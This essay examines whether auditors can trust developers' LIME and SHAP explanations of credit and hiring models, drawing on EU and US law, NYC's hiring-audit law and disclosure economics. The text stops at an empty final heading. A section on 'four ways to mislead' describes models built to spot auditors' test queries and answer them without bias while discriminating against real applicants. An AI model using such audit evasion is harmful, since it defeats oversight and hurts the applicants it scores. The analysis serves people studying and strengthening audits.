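# Can auditors trust the explanations that AI developers give of their own models?

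## What do developers tell auditors about their models, and why might it mislead?

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to score people, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to see directly why a person got a particular score. The developer, who builds or supplies the model, therefore also explains how it works. An auditor, who may be a regulator or an outside examiner acting for one, relies on that explanation when judging whether the model is lawful.

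A lender might use a new credit model that takes in dozens of facts about each applicant and returns a score, and refuse applicants whose score is too low. The regulator wants to know whether women or members of ethnic minorities do worse than other applicants with the same finances. The lender replies with a description of the model, some accuracy figures, and charts in which income and existing debt have long bars while sex and ethnicity have almost none.

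The lender knows far more than the regulator. It has the model, the training data, the versions it tried and dropped, and the code that drew the charts. It wants approval at low cost and without revealing its methods to competitors, and it may also want to keep a model that earns money by using information it should not use. The regulator has the file and perhaps the right to send the model test cases, though powers of access vary. It can approve the model, refuse it or ask for more. Applicants know little beyond their own details and the decision. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a stark version of this situation, in which a developer must let regulators query a biased model. The regulators run standard explanation software on the model and are unlikely to approve it if they detect the bias.

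Charts like the lender's are post-hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts of a model's behaviour that someone produces after building the model. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short table of points. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that developers like post-hoc explanations because they don't limit the model's complexity or require the developer to disclose it. Most post-hoc explanations are local, meaning each covers one decision, because there is no general way to summarise everything a complex model does. Some are counterfactuals ("with €10,000 more income you would have got the loan"). The lender's charts are of the other common kind, feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its influence on the decision. Two methods, LIME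 and SHAP, dominate the literature on feature attribution.

### LIME: a straight line fitted near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's answers, not its inner workings. Near a single case, a simple linear model can approximate a complicated one, just as a curve looks straight up close.

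The software first makes many altered copies of the case. For a text it deletes words, for an image it greys out patches, and for a table of numbers it typically adds random noise to the values. It then runs the model on every copy and records the answers. Next it gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, usually

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

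where $x$ is the original case, $z$ the copy, $D$ the distance between them and $\sigma$ a width that the user sets. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the answers of the real model $f$, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, as small as possible. A cap on the number of inputs in $g$ keeps the result short enough to read. The coefficients are the explanation.

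Suppose an applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and scores 50. To keep the arithmetic short, let the copies be fixed rather than random, measure distance in thousands of euros, and set the width at 2. Four copies have an altered income:

| Altered copy | Distance | Weight | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income €1,000 higher | 1 | 0.78 | 54 |
| Income €1,000 lower | 1 | 0.78 | 46 |
| Income €3,000 higher | 3 | 0.105 | 56 |
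| Income €3,000 lower | 3 | 0.105 | 44 |

Four more copies have an altered debt, and on these the score drops by exactly one point per extra €1,000. Because the copies lie evenly around the original, the best-fitting coefficient for income is the weighted sum of (income change × score) divided by the weighted sum of squared income changes:

$$\frac{0.78\times 8+0.105\times 36}{0.78\times 2+0.105\times 18}\approx 2.9 .$$

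LIME's explanation would thus be that income adds 2.9 points per €1,000 and debt subtracts 1. Close to the applicant, the score rises by 4 points per €1,000 of income, but it flattens further out, so the distant copies lower the income coefficient. The coefficient is 4.0 with a width of 1, which gives those copies almost no weight, and 2.2 if all copies are weighted equally. The model is the same each time, but "near" has no natural size, so the coefficient depends on the size someone chooses.

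The method takes little computing power. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a laptop to explain single predictions of a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Each explanation used 5,000 altered copies of the input and took less than three seconds.

### SHAP: a prediction shared out among the inputs

SHAP starts from a different question: why did this applicant score 50 when the average applicant scores 70? There are 20 points to account for, and the method divides them among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for the division from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values share out a team's winnings among its members. An input's share is

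$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in that prediction when $i$ becomes known too. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time.

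With two inputs, there are only two orders. Suppose the average prediction is 70. Knowing only the applicant's income brings it to 62, knowing only the debt brings it to 66, and knowing both gives the actual score of 50. Income moves the prediction by −8 when it comes first and by −16 when it comes second (from 66 to 50), so its share is the average, −12. Debt moves the prediction by −4 when it comes first and by −12 when it comes second, so its share is −8. The two shares add up to −20, the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's score.

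Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division with three properties they considered desirable. The shares, added to the average, must equal the prediction; an absent input must get a share of zero; and if a model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. The proof gives SHAP authority, and a developer can honestly cite it to an auditor. But the division is unique only once someone has decided what an "unknown" input means. In practice the software fills in unknown inputs with values from other cases, the reference data, which someone has to choose. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference average. At 2 points per €1,000, an applicant on €40,000 gets −12 for income if the reference cases average €46,000, and −4 if they average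 €42,000.

The number of groups $S$ doubles with every added input, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the shares with the same kind of weighted linear fit that LIME uses, but its weights come from the Shapley formula instead of a distance that the user picks. The two methods' numbers also mean different things. In the examples above, LIME's 2.9 is a rate of change near the applicant, and SHAP's −12 is a comparison with other people. If an auditor finds that the two numbers differ, that does not show that anyone lied.

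### Faithfulness, and what an explanation leaves out

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model behaves on the cases it will decide. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, which means that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. They accept that it may fail elsewhere, since an input that matters a lot overall may hardly matter for one applicant, and vice versa. They also suggest measuring how well the explanation, a linear fit, agrees with the model and showing the user the result.

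This figure measures agreement on the altered copies, which are artificial. Random noise can produce an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of employment. An explanation can fit the model closely on thousands of such invented people and still give an auditor little information about the model's decisions about real ones.

A faithful attribution also does not settle whether a model treats groups alike. To check this, auditors often start with the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the lender approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the gap is 15 percentage points. (Slack and colleagues instead use the ratio of the two rates, which is 0 when one group gets no favourable decisions.) Auditors can calculate the gap from the decisions and each person's group, without an explanation of the model, but it does not show the cause.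 Men and women may differ in income, or the model may be using sex or something that stands in for it, such as an occupation that few men have. In the last case, SHAP can correctly give sex a share of zero while the gap stays at 15 points.

### Whose interests the explanation serves

LIME and SHAP came out of work in which the person explaining and the person reading want the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which appear in message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class, so the program had learned a quirk of the dataset. A developer who discovers this is glad to know, and has no reason to adjust LIME's kernel width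 until those words disappear from the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues call such settings cooperative, and include debugging and scientific research among them. They call a setting adversarial when the parties' interests conflict. Their standard example is a refused loan, where the bank knows the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. They think the bank then has no incentive to give true insight and every incentive to make its system impossible to contest. This is somewhat too strong, because a lender with a sound model would gain from a true explanation if the regulator could tell it from a false one. But a lender with an unsound model can send a chart that looks just the same.

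### Where the law asks for an account

In the European Union, the main source of such duties is the AI Act, which places its heavier requirements on "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's trade body, confirms that these include systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness. Article 11 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to draw up technical documentation that lets authorities assess compliance. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the firm using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Neither article prescribes LIME, SHAP or any other method. Bordt and colleagues, working from the draft Act, concluded that its transparency requirement arguably did not require explanations in the computer science sense.

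Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can demand an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output affects them badly and has legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A bank that bought its model from a supplier may have to answer such a request with whatever explanation the supplier gave it.

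Most of this is not yet in force for credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed requirements including Articles 11 and 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The legislators blamed delays in setting technical standards and appointing national authorities. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore use an older model for years without having to provide the new documentation.

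The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the Omnibus did postpone the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today could expect a dispute over whether it applies yet.

The United States has had a narrower duty for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to them. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one (the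 CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*). But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The agency thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The interpretation also leaves the method open. One acceptable method is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Another is to compare the applicant with the average of those who barely passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, both methods give the same numbers as SHAP, with all applicants as the reference data in the first and those who barely passed in the second. The lender may use either method, and the two can give different leading reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for length of residence. All applicants average 32 and 22, so income is the leading reason, with a shortfall of 12 against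 7. Applicants who barely passed average 24 and 22, so length of residence is the leading reason, with a shortfall of 7 against 4.

Recent changes have loosened the American rules around this core. In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars on refusals by complex algorithms; the later one told lenders that using CFPB sample forms did not excuse ticking a reason that was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. This removed an explicit warning about AI models, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains in the regulation and its interpretation. A second change matters more for auditors. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page shows that on 22 April 2026 the agency removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral-looking practice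 that falls harder on one group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's note, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. On the agency's reading, a demographic parity gap can no longer support a claim based on effects alone. The central question becomes whether the lender used sex or race on purpose, and the lender's own account of its model bears directly on that.

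### Four ways to mislead

The simplest way for a developer to mislead an auditor is to withhold information. A lender might send a regulator accuracy figures but no attributions, or attributions for approved applicants but not for refused ones. Everything it sends is true, but the regulator has to decide what the omission means, and the lender can usually offer an innocent reason for it, such as trade secrecy or cost.

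A lender can also run LIME at several widths and SHAP with several sets of reference data, then submit the chart in which sex has the shortest bar. The lender has again forged nothing, and a regulator who repeats the calculation with the same settings will get the same chart. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough to leave a developer plenty of such choices. An analyst who tries five settings and keeps the one that "makes sense" has done the same thing, even without intending to mislead.

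A plainer deception is to explain a different model. The lender trains a second, harmless model without sex, ethnicity or any proxy for them and computes correct SHAP values for it, but keeps using the first model to decide loans. A milder version happens through neglect, when a firm updates its model every month but its documentation only once a year. An auditor who sees only the charts cannot detect either problem, and one who receives a copy of a model still has to verify that it is the model in use.

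The last way is to prepare answers for the audit. The regulator queries the same model that the lender uses, but the model contains a component that detects likely test cases and gives them unbiased decisions, while real applicants get biased ones. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because they query the model with artificial cases that are easy to tell from real people. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness to build models that discriminated on real data while both methods produced innocuous explanations. A regulator could therefore run the explanation software itself, on the right model and with its own settings, and still get a false chart.

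## When does withholding an explanation give a developer away?

Suppose a lender gives a regulator accuracy figures but no attributions. Two economics papers from 1981 imply that, under certain conditions, the regulator should assume the worst about the missing attributions, because any lender with something better to show would have shown it. Economists call this result unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, examined whether a law requiring sellers to disclose facts adds anything to a law against lying. In one example, a seller labels boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They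 take a blank label to mean that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he prints the true number.

### Five developers and one auditor

The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose five developers have each measured how much their model relies on race, and the true figures are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The auditor knows the five figures but not which developer each belongs to, and it treats a developer more harshly the more it expects that developer's model to rely on race. If a developer says nothing, the auditor assumes its figure is the average for all the developers that are still silent.

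| Still silent | Auditor's estimate for each | Who does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 0 and 10 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 30, 40 | 35 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | nobody |

Each disclosure makes the remaining group look worse, which gives the best developer left in it a reason to disclose too. In the end only the developer at 40 percent has no reason to disclose, and the auditor can infer its figure from its silence. The rounds take no time, since each developer can work through the table before filing. Vague statements don't help either, because if a developer files "no more than 30 percent", the auditor should read it as 30.

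Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which data a decision-maker sees. His examples include a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best reply is to disclose everything.

The argument holds only if nobody can forge the evidence and the developer loses nothing by disclosing it. The auditor must also know that the developer has the evidence, and must assume the worst about a developer that withholds it. If all these conditions held for AI models, a ban on false statements would be enough, and regulators would not need documentation duties like those in the EU's AI Act.

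### Evidence that nobody can forge

Grossman's argument covers only claims that a third party can easily check after the sale. For example, a buyer who finds six apples in a box labelled as holding seven can prove the label false. The argument doesn't cover a promise that the product will make the buyer happy.

An auditor can only sometimes verify a developer's figure for how much its model relies on race. A developer whose true figure is 40 percent may be able to produce a chart showing 10 percent by choosing other settings, explaining a different model or exploiting the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP. Once a bad developer can produce the same chart as a good one, a developer at 0 percent can't stand out by disclosing, so withholding a chart doesn't give the others away. The figure is close to verifiable if the auditor fixes the method and settings and can repeat the calculation on the model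 that makes the decisions, but not if the developer only sends a chart in a PDF.

Grossman also considered sellers who cannot prove quality directly, such as a maker of well-built cars. Buyers can easily see whether a car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could promise compensation if its model turned out to discriminate. But a refused applicant usually can't tell whether the model discriminated, because they don't know how it treated anyone else.

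### Developers who may have nothing to show

Company managers often withhold earnings forecasts, even when releasing them would move the share price without affecting what the firm earns. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do this because investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast at all. Some silent managers have nothing to report, and investors can't distinguish them from those withholding bad news.

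To see how much this changes, let the quality of models run evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and suppose half of all developers have no evidence, whatever their quality. Developers with evidence disclose it if their quality is at least some threshold $t$. The silent group then contains all the developers without evidence, whose average quality is ½, and a fraction $t$ of the others, whose average quality is $t/2$. The average quality of the whole silent group is

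$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,t\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,t}=\frac{1+t^2}{2(1+t)} .$$

A developer at the threshold must earn the same by disclosing, which earns it $t$, as by staying silent, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal gives $t^2+2t-1=0$, so $t=\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$. Every informed developer below 0.41 stays silent.

The auditor rates every silent developer at 0.41, which is correct on average. But those hiding evidence have an average quality of only 0.21, while those with no evidence average 0.50. The auditor underrates the developers with no evidence because it can't distinguish them from the ones hiding it.

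The same steps work for any share $p$ of developers without evidence, and the threshold comes out as $\sqrt p/(1+\sqrt p)$:

| Developers with no evidence | Informed developers stay silent below | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |

If almost all developers have evidence, staying silent is close to an admission of hiding something. If very few have it, almost half of those who do will hide it, but an inspector who investigated silent developers at random would still find nothing hidden in 19 cases out of 20.

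The row that fits model explanations depends on the developer's excuse for withholding them. "We have never calculated attributions" is a poor excuse, because running LIME takes seconds, and a regulator can remove it by ordering the calculation. Other excuses are harder to dismiss. A bank may not record applicants' race, may believe that the rule doesn't cover its system, or may have bought its model from a supplier that refuses access.

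In Dye's model, developers lack evidence by bad luck, but real developers can choose not to test. If a test is free and private, a developer should always run it, because the developer can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Avoiding the test benefits the developer only when having a record of a bad result is itself a risk, for example because a court could order the firm to hand it over. A regulator that wants developers to test their own models therefore has to consider what happens to those who test and find a problem.

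The auditor must also know how much evidence there is. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the case of an unknown amount of evidence for others. He did examine a buyer who can take in only some of it. If a salesman has twelve test results and the buyer has time for three, the salesman reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that none of the other nine is better than the worst of those. An auditor who reads three attribution charts could reason in the same way, but only if it knows that the developer made twelve. If it thinks there were three, it will take the best three for a fair sample. (Milgrom's proof treats the results as separate draws, which charts of one model under different settings are not, so it carries over only roughly.)

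### When disclosure is expensive

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, assumed that everyone knows the manager has the information but that releasing it harms the firm, for instance because competitors can use it. Suppose that disclosure harms each of the five developers as much as 6 extra percentage points of apparent reliance on race would. The developers at 0, 10 and 20 percent still disclose. Disclosing would lower the auditor's estimate for the developer at 30 from 35 to 30, but this gain of 5 points is smaller than the harm of 6. That developer therefore stays silent along with the one at 40, and the auditor can't tell them apart. If the harm is 12 points, the developer at 20 also stays silent, and if it is more than 20, nobody discloses.

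If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and developers below a threshold $t$ stay silent, the silent developers have an average quality of $t/2$. With a disclosure cost of $c$, the developer at the threshold does equally well by disclosing, which gets it $t-c$, or by staying silent, which gets it $t/2$, so $t=2c$. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst fifth silent. The auditor is still right to think badly of them, because every silent developer is worse than every one that discloses. In Dye's model, by contrast, some silent developers are excellent.

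A feature attribution takes very little computation. The main risks for the developer are revealing which inputs the model uses and giving opponents material for a lawsuit. A regulator can reduce the risk of revealing inputs by accepting confidential filings. The legal risk remains if applicants' lawyers can obtain the file, and it is greatest for the developers with the worst figures.

### Auditors who are too trusting

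Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested the sceptical inference in an experiment. One participant, the sender, learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Theory predicts that every sender with a number above 1 will reveal it, as every developer below 40 percent does in the table above.

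Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about numbers they hadn't seen, both in their guesses and in their stated beliefs, so withholding benefited the senders, as they had expected.

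Regulators know their industries better than the participants in an experiment know each other, so they may be more suspicious. But they get little feedback, because a regulator that approves a model without seeing attributions may never learn what they would have shown. An auditor that trusts silent developers can make large errors. Suppose it treats silence as a sign of average quality and keeps its estimate at 20 percent. The developers at 30 and 40 percent then stay silent and look 10 and 20 points better than they are.

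A regulator can also ignore evidence entirely. Milgrom's game has a second equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom set it aside as unnatural because he thought a buyer wouldn't ignore precise and relevant information, but a regulator might well do so if none of its staff can read model documentation.

Even a sceptical auditor may learn nothing if developers don't gain from looking better. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) point out that the classical argument requires every silent group to include someone who strictly prefers to disclose. Their main counterexample is a buyer facing a monopolist. If the buyer proves exactly how much the product is worth to them, the monopolist charges that amount and the buyer gains nothing from the purchase. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that almost any degree of disclosure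 can then be an equilibrium, including none.

A related problem can arise when a regulator simply approves or refuses models, because even the best developer may have no reason to disclose. Suppose the regulator approves any developer whose expected reliance on race is 25 percent or less. If all five stay silent, the regulator expects the average of 20 percent from each and approves them all, including those at 30 and 40. The developer at 0 gains nothing by proving that it is better than the rest. With a limit of 15 percent, silence means refusal, so the developers at 0 and 10 disclose. The regulator could get the same effect at any limit by refusing every application without the evidence. It would need the legal power to refuse on that ground, and with that power it would no longer depend on inferences from silence.

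### New York City's missing hiring audits

Several of these conditions failed at once under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that scores candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for race and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software. These audits measure outcomes and don't explain how the software works, but an employer with a bad audit, like a developer with a bad explanation, must decide whether to disclose it.

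The audits report impact ratios, meaning each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but by a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was largely firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, retail or warehouse work.

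The law's definition of a covered tool makes it impossible to infer that the other 373 employers were hiding bad results. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will need an audit, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

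*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent the notice by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Or it may have an audit and have decided not to publish it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer with no visible audit or notice has broken the law.

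Dye's model describes the situation well. Suppose that 20 out of 100 employers use a covered tool, and that the 10 with good audits publish them while the 10 with bad audits don't. Ninety employers are then silent, but only 10 of them are hiding a bad audit. A job seeker who avoided all 90 would be wrong about the other 80, which don't use a covered tool.

Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. None of this proves selective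 publication, since the employer may have stopped using the tool and auditors may remember their worst cases best. But the interviews are hard to explain if nearly all tools scored as well as those in the published audits.

Publishing was also costly, as in Verrecchia's model. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help whoever brought it. Even an employer with a good ratio can be sued. The benefit was small, because trained students often couldn't find the documents within half an hour, and ordinary applicants are unlikely to do better. An employer with an excellent audit could therefore reasonably keep it private, which makes silence even less informative.

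The regulator did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

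Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies checked had all published audits. The check left out employers that had published nothing, so a company could draw more scrutiny by publishing a flawed audit than by publishing none. Unraveling depends on the opposite response, in which people are sceptical of companies that disclose nothing.

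Accounts differ on whether the department could investigate silent employers without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells help with such audits, report that the Comptroller found the law does allow proactive enforcement, but the department rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But most test complaints went astray and the department did not routinely check silent employers, so it would have had little such evidence even if violations were common.

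*Null Compliance* proposes defining covered tools by what the software does, so that any system producing a simple score or ranking of candidates counts, however the employer uses it. It also proposes that employers file audits in a standard format in one public place. Both changes would make it easier to tell which employers owe an audit. The city could go further and require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software. An employer with a bad audit would then have to publish it, break a filing duty that clearly applies to it, or sign a false statement. Investigators could disprove that statement by finding the software.

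## What can a developer gain by choosing how its model is explained?

A regulator that refuses every application without an explanation no longer has to work out what a missing explanation means, but the developer may still choose which explanation to file. It could pick a method before seeing its results, or run several methods and file the most favorable chart. Either way, it can win approval for models that break the law. If it picks the method first, it can succeed even when the auditor knows exactly what it is doing.

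### A lax test and a rational auditor

Suppose that 30 of every 100 credit models comply with the law on discrimination, and that an auditor approves a model if it puts the chance of compliance at 50 percent or more. With no evidence it refuses all 100 models, and with a perfect test it approves 30. Now let the developers choose the test. The best one for them passes every compliant model and 3/7 of the others:

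| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 compliant models | 30 | 0 |
| 70 non-compliant models | 30 | 40 |

Exactly half of the models that pass are compliant, which is just enough for the auditor to approve them, so it approves 60 models. The auditor reasons correctly and knows that the developers picked the test to get as many approvals as possible.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) named this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their example has the same numbers. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty but still convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

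No test can get more than 60 models past an auditor that reasons correctly. The auditor's estimates must average 30 percent across all 100 models, because that is the true share of compliant models. If it approves a share $a$ of the models, each with an estimate of at least 50 percent, then $0.5a\le 0.3$ and so $a\le 0.6$. The lax test reaches this limit because models that pass get an estimate of exactly 50 percent and models that fail get zero. If the auditor requires 75 percent, the limit falls to 0.3/0.75, or 40 models, and the developers' best test passes only 1/7 of the non-compliant ones.

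The lax test benefits only the developers, not the auditor. If the auditor refused every model, it would make the right decision on 70 of them. It makes the same number of right decisions with the test, correctly approving 30 models and correctly refusing 40.

An audit of explanations might use a SHAP chart with particular reference data as its test, and pass a model if the bar for race is shorter than some limit. The developer could then make the test lax by choosing reference data that gives a short bar to 3/7 of the models that discriminate. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that, when choosing the test, the developer knows no more about its model than the auditor does. This fits a developer that settles on a method before building the model. If developers already know their models, the auditor may treat the choice of test as evidence about the model.

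### Committing to a test before seeing the result

The 60 approvals also depend on the developer committing to a test before it sees the result. In the basic model, it must then report whatever the test shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if the developer may withhold the result, as long as it cannot forge one and the auditor knows which test it ran. The auditor then treats a withheld result as a fail, by the unraveling argument.

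Medical research comes close to this. The major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient, and drug companies must submit trial designs to the American regulator in advance. Even so, many trials don't report their results on time. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a count of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, of which about 41 percent met the one-year deadline.

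Developers of scoring models usually have no such commitment to offer. A drug trial is hard to hide because it takes years and involves hospitals and patients, but a lender can compute an attribution in seconds on its own computers and delete it without anyone else knowing. European and American rules don't prescribe a method, so the lender doesn't have to name one before seeing the result.

This freedom can hurt the developer. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender that can commit gains at least as much as it would in any other form of communication with the same receiver. In *On the Price of Transparency*, Li and Zhu (2023) compare a sender that announces its rule for disclosing information with one that keeps the rule hidden. The sender that hides its rule never does better, and in some games it loses almost everything it would get by announcing the rule. An auditor that can't see how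 a developer picked its chart has good reason to discount the chart.

### Ten methods and one chart

Suppose 30 of every 100 models are compliant, and each developer can run ten explanation methods. Each method produces a chart showing how much race influences a model. The bar for race is short for every compliant model and, by mistake, for 20 percent of the non-compliant ones. If every developer runs one method, 30 compliant and 14 non-compliant models in every 100 get a short bar. An auditor who sees such a chart should estimate a 68 percent chance (30/44) that the model is compliant.

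If the developer instead runs all ten and files the best chart, a non-compliant model gets through unless every method catches it. With independent methods, the chance that at least one flatters the model is $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$. About 62 of the 70 non-compliant models then have a flattering chart to file, and the correct estimate is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times 0.89}\approx 0.32 .$$

An auditor that believes the developer ran one method still says 68 percent.

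| Methods tried | Non-compliant models with a flattering chart | Correct estimate of compliance | Models approved by an auditor that assumes one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% | 44 |
| 2 | 36% | 54% | 55 |
| 3 | 49% | 47% | 64 |
| 5 | 67% | 39% | 77 |
| 10 | 89% | 32% | 92 |

Three hidden attempts are enough to bring the correct estimate below the 50 percent the auditor requires. With ten hidden attempts, the developers get 92 models approved. This exceeds the limit of 60 because that limit applies only when the auditor interprets the evidence correctly.

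An auditor that knows about all ten methods can ask for all ten charts. A compliant model will have ten flattering charts, and a non-compliant model has about a one in ten million chance of the same result. If the auditor suspects that developers tried ten methods but cannot find out, it should put the chance that a model with a flattering chart is compliant at 32 percent. It should then refuse every developer, including the 30 with compliant models. Those 30 would gain if they could prove that they had tried only one method.

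### When the auditor expects hidden tests

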